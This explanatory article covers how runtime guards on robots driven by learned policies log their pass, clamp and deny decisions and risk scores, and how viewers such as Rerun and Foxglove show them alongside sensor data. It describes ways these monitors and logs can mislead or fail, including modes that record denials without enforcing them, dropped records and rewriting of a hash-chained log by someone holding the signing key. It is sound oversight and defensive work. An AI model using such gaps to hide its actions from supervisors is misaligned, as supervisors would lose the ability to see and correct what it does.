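# Showing AI safety decisions, risk scores and sensor data together to the people who supervise robots

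## The robot, the guard and the person at the screen

Robots are increasingly controlled by learned models instead of programs that engineers wrote line by line. Such a model, called a policy, takes in camera images, distance measurements and the robot's own speed and position, and outputs the next movement. No one can list in advance everything a policy will propose, so engineers often put a guard between it and the motors, which is software that checks each proposed action. The guard may pass the action unchanged, clamp it (alter it to fit a limit, for example by lowering the speed) or deny it (stop the robot from carrying it out). Each of these responses is a safety decision. Many guards also compute a risk score, a number or level that represents the current danger.

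People who supervise such robots from a distance use a screen. Software can show the guard's decisions and the risk score on one timeline with data from cameras, joints and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). When the robot stops, the supervisor can see at that point on the timeline which rule stopped it and what the sensors registered. It is less certain that people read such a display correctly. They can learn to ignore it after false alarms, and a tidy screen can mislead them about what the robot is doing.

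### One cycle of 20 milliseconds

Negri's slides for a safety workshop at MIT, *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), describe a wheeled robot that carries goods between storage racks and picking stations in a warehouse where people walk about. It drives at up to 2 m/s, about the pace of a slow jog. Its lidar sweeps the full circle 30 times a second, and a forward camera delivers 30 frames a second. The example here adds a policy that proposes a speed and a direction 50 times a second (a rate assumed for easy arithmetic) and a guard that checks each proposal. Each cycle then lasts 20 ms, in which the robot at full speed covers 4 cm.

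The guard's rules can come from the same slides. The robot may go no faster than 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 m, and it must stay farther from people than its braking distance. Suppose it is driving at 1.8 m/s when a picker steps out from behind a rack 1.6 m ahead. The times below are illustrative.

| Time in the cycle | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Sensor reading | The latest lidar sweep puts a person at 1.6 m; the wheel sensors give 1.8 m/s |
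| 2–12 ms | Proposal | The policy proposes to carry on at 1.8 m/s |
| 12–14 ms | Check | The guard finds a person inside 2 m and clamps the speed to 1.0 m/s |
| 14 ms | Motor command | The motor controller receives 1.0 m/s |
| 14–20 ms | Stored record | The guard writes down the proposal, the command it sent, the rule that applied and the time |

The last row is the decision record. Guard software such as DAM, the Detachable Action Monitor, writes one for every decision, passes included.

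The camera and the lidar run more slowly than the policy. In 100 ms the policy makes five proposals from three camera frames, so it bases some proposals on a frame it has already used. A viewer that pairs each decision with the frame nearest in time can therefore show a frame that arrived just after the decision and was not available to the policy or the guard.

The wheels lag as well. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 0.4 s, or 20 cycles, to slow from 1.8 to 1.0 m/s. It travels 56 cm in that time, which leaves it 1.04 m from a picker who has stood still. Throughout those 20 cycles the record shows a command of 1.0 m/s while the robot moves faster, so a record needs both the commanded speed and the actual speed. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for a robot's equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder, with separate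 fields for the value demanded of a motor and the value it reached. The draft also includes a field for the robot's own clock, in case it disagrees with the recorder's, and one for a decision code with its reason. The decision field is optional, so a recorder can comply with the draft without recording why the robot stopped. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The draft's worked example stores 400 records, which would cover eight seconds at 50 records a second.

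If the picker had stepped out 0.9 m from the robot, slowing down would not have been enough. The robot needs 0.81 m to stop from 1.8 m/s. A guard that denies the command and orders a stop within one cycle leaves about 5 cm to spare. Negri requires a stop command within 100 ms of detection in 95% of cases, but a guard that took the full 100 ms would stop the robot 9 cm too far. A person at a screen could not stop it in time, because the robot travels 1.8 m in the second it takes someone to notice and press a button. The guard therefore has to make the emergency stop. The person then decides what should happen next, and for that they need to know what the guard was checking.

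### Whether the robot can, and whether it should

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of safety. Action safety concerns whether a command respects joint limits, avoids collisions and keeps forces safe. Decision safety concerns whether the behaviour suits the situation. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, even if the movement respects its joint limits and hits nothing. This term is easily confused with "safety decision", which means a guard's verdict on either action safety or decision safety. Human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable and trust it to the right degree.

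They propose two separate checks because a filter that computes collisions cannot recognise that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a given context, while a language model that can recognise this cannot enforce anything fast enough to prevent a collision. The decision gate screens plans and can require a new plan or ask the user what they meant. The action gate alters or blocks motor commands just before execution.

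Suppose warehouse staff have taped off an aisle after a spill and the robot plans a route through it. Every 20 ms command along that route may be physically faultless, so an action gate would pass them all. A decision gate should reject the route once, before the robot sets off. On a timeline, the picker's event appears as a run of 20 clamps that ends by itself, while the taped aisle appears as a single denial, after which the robot may stand waiting for an answer. A supervisor who sees only the word "denied" for both cannot tell which event needs a person.

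Denying an action can also create a hazard. Kim and colleagues imagine a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot mid-motion, still holding the pan. They propose that the gates work together so that the robot widens its clearance from 0.3 m to 1.0 m, slows down and puts the pan farther away. Theirs is a position paper, and its scenarios illustrate the design but don't test it. Kim and colleagues also concede that the policy and the guard may be wrong in the same cases. Both may rely on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, and such models often share training data. When such a guard approves the policy's proposed action, the supervisor therefore doesn't have a fully independent check.

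### Sensor streams, risk scores and safety decisions

Three kinds of data reach the screen. A sensor stream is a time-stamped sequence of measurements from one sensor, such as video, lidar sweeps or wheel speeds. The risk score is a single value that rises and falls. Safety decisions are discrete, with one verdict per cycle.

Video of the robot stopping in front of a picker doesn't show why it stopped, and the remedy depends on the cause. The guard may have denied a command, the policy may have proposed a speed of zero, a worker may have pressed the stop button, or the navigation software may have found no way round.

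The decision log shows which of these happened, but not whether the guard was right. An entry such as "person within braking distance, denied" records what the guard computed from its inputs. Negri discusses a robot that stops for too long with nobody there because the vision model has misclassified an object. In other failures Negri discusses, the system can miss a person who is there, because workers wear yellow vests that the model wasn't trained to handle, or because a passing robot blocks the lidar for 67 ms just as someone walks into the blind spot. If the guard relies on the same perception, its log shows only passes for those moments, and a supervisor would have to look at the camera image to find the person.

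A risk score shows how close an accepted action came to the limit, which a verdict alone does not. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes a learned module that estimates the danger of each action before the robot executes it. The module accepts the action at low risk, corrects it slightly at moderate risk and switches to a recovery action at high risk. Because this score determines the verdict, a slow rise over a long series of accepted actions gives early warning of a correction. However, the score does not identify the hazard, and a score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of collision only if someone has checked the scores against how often collisions followed.

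Kim and colleagues object to single scores for a related reason. In their warehouse example, a robot has to locate an object in poor light. Given only a low confidence score, the guard can do little except let the robot go ahead or stop it. If the monitoring software instead reports how uncertain the position is in each direction, the guard can keep a margin of 8 cm where the uncertainty is high and 2 cm where it is low. Their argument is about the guard, but it arguably applies to the person at the screen too, who can do more with a marked region in the camera view than with a dial showing a single score.

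These data are kept in different places outside the laboratory, and often inside it too. Klein and Jeong (2026), in *Autonomous mobile robot operations in production logistics*, note that different software components usually produce and store a robot's job orders, dispatch events and physical state, and that people then analyse them separately. They recorded all three together for one transport robot over nine eight-hour shifts, collecting 1,382 jobs, 19,352 dispatch events and 140,386 observations of position, speed, battery and faults. An analyst can use the joined records to work out whether a late delivery resulted from a late order, a long wait at a station, a blocked path or a detour to the charger. The dispatch events are not safety decisions, so the dataset supports the case for joining safety records only by analogy.

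Their robot generated about 2,150 dispatch events per eight-hour shift. A guard that decides 50 times a second would make 1.44 million decisions in that time. Negri allows up to 40 robots in one zone, which would mean 2,000 decisions a second with a guard on each. Nobody can read that many decisions as text, which is why there is interest in showing them graphically.

### Seconds for the operator, hours for the investigator

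An operator and an investigator may need different things when a robot stops. The operator supervises the robot while it runs and has seconds to decide whether to leave it alone, send a colleague to look, or halt the other robots in the aisle. The investigator comes afterwards and has hours or days to find the cause. An investigator can replay the same two seconds thirty times and write a script to test a suspicion, but an operator who tried that would miss what the robot did next.

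*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes how operators decide when to intervene if they have only the robot's behaviour to go by. Participants watched an autonomous robot explore an area and could take over. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or making no progress. Experienced participants gave it more time and stepped in when they noticed inefficiency or failure, though one of them later thought the robot would have corrected itself. A robot that its guard has rightly stopped looks the same from the outside as one that is stuck. On this evidence, a novice who could not see the safety decision would be inclined to intervene in both cases.

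Many operators will not be engineers, and some will work on their feet. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on "robot wranglers", the people who set up, watch over and troubleshoot robots in hospitals, museums and warehouses. Of the 36 papers analysed, ten describe wranglers with training for the role, four describe wranglers without it, and the rest do not make this clear. Eighteen describe physically handling the robot, and only six describe work done without touching it. A display for wranglers has to make sense to someone who has just returned to the screen.

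Negri's slides apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for hazards in the way controllers, people and machines interact. The analysis assumes a baseline robot design, which Negri does not present as a description of Amazon's fleet. In this design, the operator receives periodic logs but no live view of how the AI is performing, and the built-in safety logic has two states, normal and emergency stop. In one scenario, a site runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and the delay in processing sensor data grows from 22 to 180 ms. At full speed, each robot then travels 36 cm before it responds to what it has sensed. No component has failed, and the operator has no way to notice the delay.

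The remedy in the slides is a supervising layer with graduated responses and live indicators for the operator: the share of hazards detected, response time, and how well fallback measures work. These indicators would reveal the slow response in the overcrowded warehouse. They would be less useful to an operator with one stopped robot in view, because they describe the system's overall performance and not the reason for a particular denial. If an indicator worsens by more than 5%, someone must begin an investigation within 24 hours, a timescale that suits an investigator even though the requirement appears under a heading that names the operator. The framework was still in development in March 2026, and a trial on ten robots had yet to be scheduled, so its figures are targets.

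*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that grades a robot's transparency separately for each group of people who depend on it. For accident investigators, the grades rise from playback of the robot's surroundings, through logs of sensor data, decisions and reasons, to tools for visualising the log. For users, they rise from a manual to a robot that can answer "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if…?". Only the investigators' grades include visualising the log, and no grade for users requires a live display of decisions. The drafters disagreed over whether a plain log was enough or whether people needed an explanation, which is easier to understand but adds the machine's interpretation and possibly its errors. Unlike an investigator, an operator usually has no time to check an explanation against the raw data before relying on it.

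Most robotics viewers are designed mainly for people investigating what went wrong. Rerun, which makes an open-source viewer, begins its introductory course with an example in which a robot did something wrong yesterday and someone spends the afternoon aligning a 4 GB folder of files that do not line up in time. Rerun lists robotics, perception, machine-learning and autonomy teams as its intended readers. Foxglove, another viewer, offers help with triaging incidents and finding root causes. The documentation for ROS 2, a widely used set of software for building robots, presents Foxglove as a tool for robotics developers. Both viewers can show live data, and an engineer can drive a robot remotely through Foxglove. But someone needs an engineer's knowledge to choose and arrange the panels and to recognize what normal data looks like.

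DAM has a console explicitly meant for operators as well as developers. It mainly shows whether the guard is running, whether it passed, clamped or rejected the latest action, which layer of the guard decided, and whether the check still fits into the cycle. An operator can take this in at a glance, but would still need to look at the aisle to judge whether the guard was right to stop the robot.

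## What guard software records when it denies an action

After a guard denies an action, investigators rely on its records to learn what the policy proposed, which rule applied and what the motors did instead. DAM's developers have published its design, log format and console guides, so outsiders can trace a denial from the guard's check to the console display.

DAM's developers call it experimental research software and warn that it is not a certified safety system. They also use it for a thesis, with built-in experiments on false triggers and on the quality of failure records. Before version 0.5.0, those experiments returned placeholder constants. They now run the actual guards, but the release notes don't include results. Comparable tools for recording decisions are at a similar stage, and several have run only on simulated machines or synthetic data.

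### Four layers and one verdict

DAM guards robot arms. By default it runs 50 cycles a second, with up to four layers of checks in each cycle. DAM's *Guard Stack Explained* works through an example for most layers, and DAM's *Guards Reference* gives the default hardware limits.

| Layer | What it checks | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, unfamiliar states | Whether the sensor data resemble the policy's training data | A policy trained at heights up to 0.5 m finds the arm at 2 m | Denial |
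| L1, motion | Joint positions, speeds and accelerations, and the position of the hand | A joint speed of 2.0 rad/s against a limit of 1.0 | Clamp, or denial if the hand is outside its permitted space |
| L2, task | Whether the command suits the current step of the job | A command to open the gripper away from the drop zone | Clamp that drops the gripper command; denial for most other violations |
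| L3, hardware | Temperature, current and error codes of the motors | A motor hotter than 70 °C | Denial |

A clamp can change more than the value that broke a limit. Suppose the policy proposes speeds of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5 rad/s for three joints, each with a limit of 1.0. DAM scales all three by the same factor and sends 1.0, 0.25 and 0.25. Two joints within their limits slow down too, and an investigator who looks only at those joints will see that their speeds changed but find no violation. When the hand is outside its permitted space, DAM denies the action because it cannot determine which joints to adjust.

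The software applies the most restrictive verdict, so one denial is enough to deny an action, and one clamp is enough to clamp it if no layer denies it. In the design document, DAM (2026), if several layers deny the same action, the overall verdict includes only the reason from the highest layer. If a motor overheated while the robot violated its permitted space, the overall verdict would include only the overheating, and the reader would have to open the entries for the individual guards to see the other violation.

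A check that crashes or times out also counts as a denial. DAM's *Safety Model* calls this the most important rule, and it is sensible because the alternative is to let an unchecked command through. However, a programming error can then stop an arm that is in no danger, so the design includes a label for whether a fault came from the environment, the guard's own code, or a missed deadline. The published example of a stored guard entry can record the verdict "fault" and a reason, but it does not include that label.

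After a denial, DAM starts a fallback, which may hold the arm in place, back it away slowly, wait and try again, or trigger an emergency stop. The arm may therefore still move after an action is denied.

### Two ways to compute a risk level

DAM sets the risk level on its gauge by counting verdicts over the last ten seconds. By default, five clamps raise the level from normal to elevated. One denial raises it to critical and alerts the operator, and two denials raise it to emergency and stop the robot.

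At 50 cycles a second the window holds 500 verdicts, so five clamps (1%) are enough to raise the level. An ordinary acceleration can produce that many. In one of DAM's examples, a joint turns at 0.5 rad/s, the policy proposes 2.0 rad/s, and a limit of 3 rad/s² lets the speed rise by only 0.06 rad/s per cycle. If the policy keeps proposing 2.0 rad/s, the joint takes half a second to reach that speed, and DAM clamps 24 proposals in a row on the way. The gauge changes to elevated at the fifth clamp and stays there for almost ten seconds after the last one, although nothing dangerous has happened.

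The step from critical to emergency can take only 20 ms if the policy repeats a denied proposal in the next cycle and the guard checks and denies it again. In that case, the robot will have stopped before the operator has read the alert.

The gauge's count of interventions also doesn't reflect how large each correction was or whether the guard had a rule for the hazard at all, so it is only loosely related to how much danger there is. DAM has no built-in collision checker and cannot detect people. If an arm swung towards a colleague, the gauge would stay at "normal" as long as the arm's joints kept within their limits, unless the user had added their own check.

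The design document defines the levels inconsistently. One part lists three levels and puts the emergency stop at "critical", while another lists four and reserves the stop for "emergency". The console and DAM's *Glossary* use four. According to the *Glossary*, delays in the control cycle also affect the level, but the thresholds in the design document count only clamps and denials.

*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, the Chalmers thesis by Chen and Nan, takes the other route and estimates danger from the robot's situation and the proposed action. Its learned module produces two numbers, a collision risk between 0 and 1 and a running cost for getting close to obstacles or heading into them. The module then works through a series of conditions:

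1. If the robot is not moving towards the nearest obstacle, the proposed action goes ahead unchanged.
2. If the collision risk is high, the obstacle very close and the robot approaching it, a recovery program takes over.
3. Otherwise the module looks for a safer action nearby if the risk is high, if a moderate risk coincides with a high cost, or if its two internal risk estimates disagree strongly.
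4. It uses the safer action only if that lowers the estimated risk by a set margin. If it finds none, the original action goes ahead.

A high score can therefore appear beside an unchanged action either because the robot is moving away from a wall or because it is heading for one and has no better action available. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the distance, the direction of approach and the outcome of the search as well as the score.

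The module reduced collisions in simulation. When an arm had to reach past an obstacle, episodes with a collision fell from 70 in 100 to none. In a task where the arm carried an object over a wall, they fell from 94% to 13% of 150 trials. For one of those trials, Chen and Nan plot the distance to the wall, both risk estimates, the height of the hand and the interventions on the same time axis. The risk estimate rises well before the unguarded arm touches the wall. The guarded arm finishes in 64 steps without a collision, with 18 small corrections and 7 steps under the recovery program.

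That means the guard intervened in about two steps out of five, and the average over all the trials is similar. Chen and Nan caution against counting each intervention as a prevented collision, because nobody observes what the original action would have done. They also warn that if the guard intervenes in dangerous states and no collision follows, the stored data pair high danger with a good outcome, and a module trained on them may come to underestimate the danger. A manager who wants to use a log of denials to count accidents avoided needs the same caution.

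### From the log to the console

According to DAM's *Loopback Logging*, the software writes to MCAP, a file format that holds many time-stamped data streams together. In every cycle, DAM stores the joint sensor readings, the proposed and validated actions, the time each stage took, and each active guard's verdict and reason. It holds recent camera images in a temporary buffer and saves them only around a denial or fault, though a user can choose to save them for clamps too. With one or two cameras, the developers expect 10 to 50 MB of data an hour.

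When DAM denies an action, it leaves the fields for the validated action empty and records the name of the fallback, such as "hold position". The published format has no field for the commands that the fallback then sends to the motors, so an investigator has to work out what the arm did from the joint positions in the following cycles.

The console's timeline shows these entries as a state lane, a strip with one bar per cycle, coloured green for a pass, amber for a clamp, and red for a denial or a fault. The view covers 10,000 cycles, or 3 minutes 20 seconds at 50 cycles a second. Clicking a bar opens that cycle's joint angles, forces and per-guard reasons. If DAM saved images, the console shows them from two seconds before the violation to two seconds after.

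Some of the reasons DAM records are clear on their own. In an example from the log format, motor 3 reaches 82 °C against a limit of 80 °C, and DAM switches from slowing the arm down to an emergency stop. For other events, DAM's *Console Walkthrough* gives a procedure that suits an investigator better than an operator. The user reads the layer, the guard's name and the reason, then opens the configuration file, finds the matching rule and decides whether the event was expected.

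The RoboSAPIENS dashboard, which shows the state of a robot's software components, includes far less about each decision. Its timeline covers the last 15 seconds. One row shows "trustworthiness" as short spikes, green when another program sends "true" and red when it sends "false". A pop-up repeats the result for five seconds. That message doesn't include the proposed command, the applied command or a reason. An operator who looks away for 20 seconds can miss a red spike, and the log panel shows only the last ten lines. The tutorial includes a program that generates demonstration data but describes no trial with operators.

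### Where the record can mislead

DAM has three modes. In "enforce" mode it applies its verdicts. In "monitor" mode it runs the checks and logs the results but sends the policy's original command to the motors, which shows how often a new rule would interfere. "Log only" mode also leaves the command unchanged, but the design document is inconsistent about whether the checks run. The document's annotated sample configuration is set to "log only", so if someone copied it, DAM would record the arm's activity without intervening.

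When an arm in monitor mode moves its hand outside the permitted space, the guard records a denial, but the arm still carries out the action. This contradicts the log's documentation, which states that a denied action did not execute. The published format has no field for the mode. The recording contains a fingerprint of the configuration file, but a user can override the mode when starting DAM and load new limits while the arm is running. The safest way to check whether the action executed is to compare the proposed joint positions with the measured ones in the cycles that follow.

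The record can also fail to flag clamps. According to the logging documentation, the summary field for clamps is true only if a guard clamped the action and the user has switched on images for clamps, which are off by default. An investigator who filters by that field could find no clamps in a recording that contains hundreds. In the documentation's sample action entry, the field for a clamp is false even though one joint has a proposed position of 1.6 rad and a validated position of 1.57 rad. The entry is only an illustration, but comparing the two positions is a better test than relying on the field.

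A green bar may also appear when a guard had no data to check. The L3 guard returns a pass when it receives no hardware status, despite DAM's rule that a guard that cannot decide should deny. By default, L0 shows a denial only on the third abnormal observation in a row, so that a single bad reading does not stop the arm.

DAM can lose records while the robot arm keeps moving. It holds up to 256 records in a queue and drops new ones when the queue is full. If the program that writes them to disk crashes, for example because the disk is full, the control loop keeps running. This prevents a storage fault from stopping the robot, but investigators cannot treat a gap in the log as evidence that nothing happened.

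If the guard misses a person in the arm's path, it doesn't deny the action, so DAM doesn't save the camera frames that would show the person before they disappear from the buffer. The ROS 2 tool presented on the Open Robotics forum in *event-triggered MCAP clips from a continuous ROS 2 recording (preroll included)* doesn't depend on a guard in this way. It cuts clips from a continuous recording when either a fault detector or an operator's button triggers it, so a supervisor who noticed a near miss could keep the images. The length of DAM's clips is uncertain, because its *Glossary* gives 30 seconds on each side of a violation and its logging page gives 10 seconds.

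A record can be accurate even when the rule it reports is wrong. Before version 0.5.0, DAM's sample settings for one robot arm allowed a supply voltage of 6.0 to 8.5 V, although the arm ran on 12 V. According to the release notes, this could stop a normally powered arm immediately. The log would have given the measured voltage and the limit correctly, but a reader would have needed to know the hardware to see that the limit was wrong.

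Layer numbers may differ between recordings from different versions. The April 2026 design puts the motion checks under L1 in one place, but in another it puts them under L2 and uses L1 for a simulation that looks for collisions. A sample console message also puts the motion guard in L2, while the documentation for version 0.7.0 lists motion under L1. The guard's name and the software version in the recording are therefore a better guide than the layer number.

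### A wheel-slip stop as a test case

In a 2026 thread on the Open Robotics forum, *The accountability gap in ROS2*, participants discussed what a record of a denied action should contain. The user altunbulakemre75 opened the thread by complaining that ROS 2 recordings show what a robot did but don't link a stop to the written rule behind it. zc_Liu replied with a small guard for wheeled robots, first named ros2_kinematic_guard and later runtime_integrity.

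The guard sits between the navigation software and the wheel driver, and compares the commanded motion with the motion the robot reports. The developer's announcement of the package, *Detecting execution collapse before hard E-stop*, explains that an ordinary timeout checks only whether a command has arrived recently, not whether the robot is moving as commanded. The guard is meant to act before the certified emergency stop and does not replace it.

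In the published example, the navigation software requests 0.8 m/s and the guard sends 0 m/s to the wheels. The record lists wheel slip as the main cause, "brake and resync" as the response and 5.391 as the "residual", a measure of the difference between the commanded and actual motion.

A reader can tell from the two speeds that the guard removed the whole command, but not whether the robot stopped. At the braking rate assumed for the warehouse robot, 2 m/s², stopping from 0.8 m/s takes 0.4 s and 16 cm, and it may take longer if the wheels slip. The record has no measured speed to check the diagnosis against. It also omits the threshold for the residual, so a reader cannot tell whether 5.391 was just over the limit or far beyond it.

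The two developers then agreed on a somewhat longer list, which adds the time, the guard's identity, the source of the motion data and the length of the period the guard examined. altunbulakemre75's own project, called kernel and later Kyvern in the thread, adds the rule number and the rule set version. The developer of Quaill, a program that checks finished recordings, asks for a record of who was in control at each moment: the robot's software, an identified person, nobody, or unknown. Together, the proposals give six items that a decision record needs.

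| Item | Published wheel-slip record | DAM's log |
|---|---|---|
| Requested command | 0.8 m/s | Proposed joint positions and speeds |
| Applied command | 0 m/s | Validated positions and speeds; empty after a denial |
| Cause | Wheel slip, residual 5.391 | Guard, layer and reason |
| Rule version | Missing | Fingerprint of the configuration file, stored once per recording |
| Time | Missing, but in the agreed list | Time and cycle number |
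| Who was in control | Missing | No field in the published format |

DAM's modes suggest recording a seventh item, whether the guard was enforcing its decisions at the time. Without it, someone reading the other six items can't tell whether the denial took effect.

### Whether existing tools are enough

Forum user gbiggs doubted that much of this was new. Engineers already use requirements-tracing tools, which link a written requirement to the parts of the system that fulfil it. Guards stop robots or cap their speed without an elaborate record because safety standards, such as those for mobile robots in factories, specify this. A log file with a spreadsheet may be a poor method that scales badly, but gbiggs saw no reason an auditor would have to reject it.

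altunbulakemre75 gave way on two of these points. Stop functions do work for mobile robots under ISO 3691-4, a safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, and the claim about audits had been too strong. The reply on tracing was narrower. Suppose a robot hits a pedestrian and a safety officer asks which version of the rules was running at 14:32:07, which rule applied, and whether anyone has changed either since. Tracing tools document the design, whereas these questions concern one moment of operation. A log and a spreadsheet can answer them only if the officer trusts the company that kept them.

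DAM's log gives this reply some support, because its configuration fingerprint dates from the start of a recording and the limits may have changed since. But the collision in the argument is hypothetical. Nobody in the thread describes an investigation that failed because it lacked such a record, and most of the people arguing for new records were developing one. gbiggs agreed that robotics needs better ways to work out why something happened from what happened. Laborious investigations suit aerospace, where accidents are rare, but gbiggs thought they would not suit autonomous robots.

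### What a hash chain can and cannot prove

Several of these projects use a hash chain to make their logs more trustworthy. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different fingerprint. Each record in the chain contains the hash of the record before it. Suppose record 47 describes the wheel-slip stop and someone later changes the requested speed from 0.8 to 0.3 m/s. The new hash of record 47 no longer matches the one stored in record 48. Correcting record 48 changes its hash too, so it no longer matches the one stored in record 49, and so on to the end of the log.

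A forger who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash. Digital signatures prevent this only if the forger lacks the signing key, and the company that runs the robot may well hold that key. The projects therefore send the latest hash to an outside witness or a timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. In Kyvern, this still allowed someone with the key to rewrite the chain, discard the old receipts and obtain new ones. Sentinel Ledger, a recorder by the forum user JakPot42, guards against this by checking how long after the records the receipts were issued, and Kyvern's developer later reported adding the same check.

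None of this shows that a record was true when the software wrote it. If the lidar missed a person and the software recorded a pass, the chain preserves that incorrect pass. The chain also cannot show that the rule was a good one or reveal an event that was never logged.

Sentinel Ledger addresses that last problem by placing the recorder in the path of the command. It logs what the planner requested, what the guard allowed, which rule applied and a hash of the software and rules in force before forwarding the command. A small gate at the motor accepts a command only if it arrives inside a record that continues the chain. The gate cannot check whether the record reached the disk, and JakPot42 concedes that one unrecorded command can get through before the gap becomes visible. The system runs on a simulated conveyor. An AI coding assistant wrote the code, and JakPot42 reviewed the specification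 and the results.

Kyvern returns a decision only after saving the record to disk, and reports an error if it cannot save it. It does not check commands at the motor, so it cannot stop a command that gets there by another route. DAM keeps the arm running even when its recorder fails. Neither choice is safe in every situation. Halting a warehouse robot because the disk is full may only cause a delay, but suddenly halting a household robot with a hot pan would be dangerous.

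Quaill has the most detailed published test. Its developer ran real ROS 2 recording software with a fake robot, and a scripted operator took control of the robot twice. All 1,694 links in Quaill's signed chain matched messages in the recording. The checker software identified the operator in control at 20 seconds and showed that this operator had manual control from 6.45 to 26.69 seconds. It takes these times from the signed links because anyone able to change the ordinary timestamps could make a human takeover appear to coincide with an accident.

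The developer also made parts of the system fail. When the recorder failed early, it left an empty file. When the developer restarted the program that builds the chain, the checker treated the gap as inserted messages and wrongly reported tampering, a bug the developer has since fixed. When the fake robot ran without Quaill's additions, as most robots do today, the checker could not assess who was in control or whether the recording was complete. The developer is still asking other forum members for a recording in which a person takes over a real robot.

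## What the documentation of Rerun and Foxglove shows they can display

Supervisors need software that shows a guard's decision records beside the camera, lidar and wheel data, and Rerun and Foxglove can both do this. In each viewer, the user moves a cursor along a time bar, and the pictures, plots and lanes show the data for that moment. However, some default settings can make the viewer display a correct recording in a misleading way.

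### Streams, clocks and files

Foxglove receives data as messages on named topics, such as one for the camera and one for the guard's decisions. In Rerun, each stream belongs to an "entity" with a file-like path, such as `guard/decision`, so a user can display everything under `guard` with one setting.

The viewers differ more in how they handle time. According to *Playback*, Foxglove delivers messages to every panel in order of their "log time", which in a recording is typically when the robot stored the message. A message can also contain a header stamp from the sensor software, a time field that the engineers have defined, or a publish time, which is usually closer to the event than the log time is. Plots and state lanes can use any of these times, but playback still follows log time.

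A Rerun recording can have several timelines, and the user picks which one the viewer uses to arrange the data. In an example from Rerun's *Events and Timelines*, each camera image has a frame number, a capture time and a receive time. Rerun also adds the time the program logged the data, unless someone switches this off. A timeline can also measure distance in millimetres, so an investigator could compare two runs down the same aisle shelf by shelf, even if the robot drove faster on one.

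Changing the timeline can remove data from the screen, because Rerun lists only the streams that have entries on the selected timeline. If the camera images have a capture time but the guard's decisions do not, the decisions disappear when the user switches to capture time.

Both viewers open files in MCAP, the format DAM uses for its logs. Each message has a log time and a publish time. If no publish time is available, the program writing the file has to enter the log time instead. Equal times can therefore mean that the delay was very short or that nobody measured it.

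When Rerun imports an MCAP file, it creates a timeline for each of these times and another for the time stamps inside ROS 2 messages. According to the release notes for Rerun 0.35, earlier versions left custom ROS 2 messages off that last timeline, and a guard's decisions may well be custom messages. Version 0.35 can also convert a damaged MCAP file that lacks its summary and index, and it can convert a long recording in separate time ranges. In Rerun's own test on a 20 GB file, using 32 ranges cut peak memory from about 26 GB to 1.4 GB.

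### One layout in two viewers

A useful screen for the warehouse robot has the camera and 3D scene at the top, with the risk score, safety decisions and reasons underneath.

| Data | Rerun view | Foxglove panel |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Spatial2DView | Image |
| Lidar, robot and paths | Spatial3DView | 3D |
| Risk score and its threshold | TimeSeriesView | Plot |
| Safety decisions | StateTimelineView | State Transitions |
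| Reasons | TextLogView | Log |

In Rerun, the robot's software calls a logging function for each item. The sketch below follows the calls in Rerun's documentation. It assumes that other code logs the camera images and lidar sweeps on the same two timelines, "frame" and "robot_time".

```python
import numpy as np
import rerun as rr
import rerun.blueprint as rrb

rr.init("warehouse_robot", spawn=True)

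# Names and colours for the state lane
rr.log("guard/decision", rr.StateConfiguration(
    values=["pass", "clamped", "denied"],
    labels=["Pass", "Clamped", "Denied"],
    colors=[0x4CAF50FF, 0xFFC107FF, 0xEF5350FF],
), static=True)

# Call this after every decision, passes included
def log_decision(frame, time_ns, score, limit, verdict, reason):
    rr.set_time("frame", sequence=frame)  # the frame the guard used
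    rr.set_time("robot_time", timestamp=np.datetime64(time_ns, "ns"))
    rr.log("risk/score", rr.Scalars(score))
    rr.log("risk/limit", rr.Scalars(limit))
    rr.log("guard/decision", rr.StateChange(state=verdict))
    if verdict != "pass":
        rr.log("guard/reason",
               rr.TextLog(reason, level=rr.TextLogLevel.WARN))

rr.send_blueprint(rrb.Blueprint(rrb.Vertical(
    rrb.Horizontal(
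        rrb.Spatial2DView(origin="/camera", name="Camera"),
        rrb.Spatial3DView(origin="/world", name="Lidar and paths"),
    ),
    rrb.TimeSeriesView(origin="/risk", name="Risk score"),
    rrb.StateTimelineView(origin="/guard", name="Safety decisions"),
    rrb.TextLogView(origin="/guard", name="Reasons"),
)))
```

If the engineer leaves out the colours, Rerun computes a colour from the text of each state, so "denied" could appear green.

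The sketch logs the threshold with every score, so the recording preserves the limit that applied at the time. In Foxglove, an engineer can type the threshold into the Plot panel as a reference line. That is quicker, but the number is saved in the layout, not the recording. If the company later changes the limit from 0.7 to 0.6 and updates the layout, old recordings will appear with the new limit, and a score of 0.65 that was acceptable at the time will look like a violation. Plotting the threshold from the guard's messages avoids this.

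If the robot already publishes its decisions, Foxglove can show them in the state lane without added logging code. The user enters an expression that selects the verdict field, then sets names and colours. An engineer can also define the panel in Python, as in the example in Foxglove's *StateTransitions*. The time-based panels should cover the same interval, and Rerun and Foxglove each have a setting that links their time axes. If the axes aren't linked, someone who zooms in on the risk score may compare two seconds of scores with thirty seconds of decisions.

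### The denied path beside the path taken

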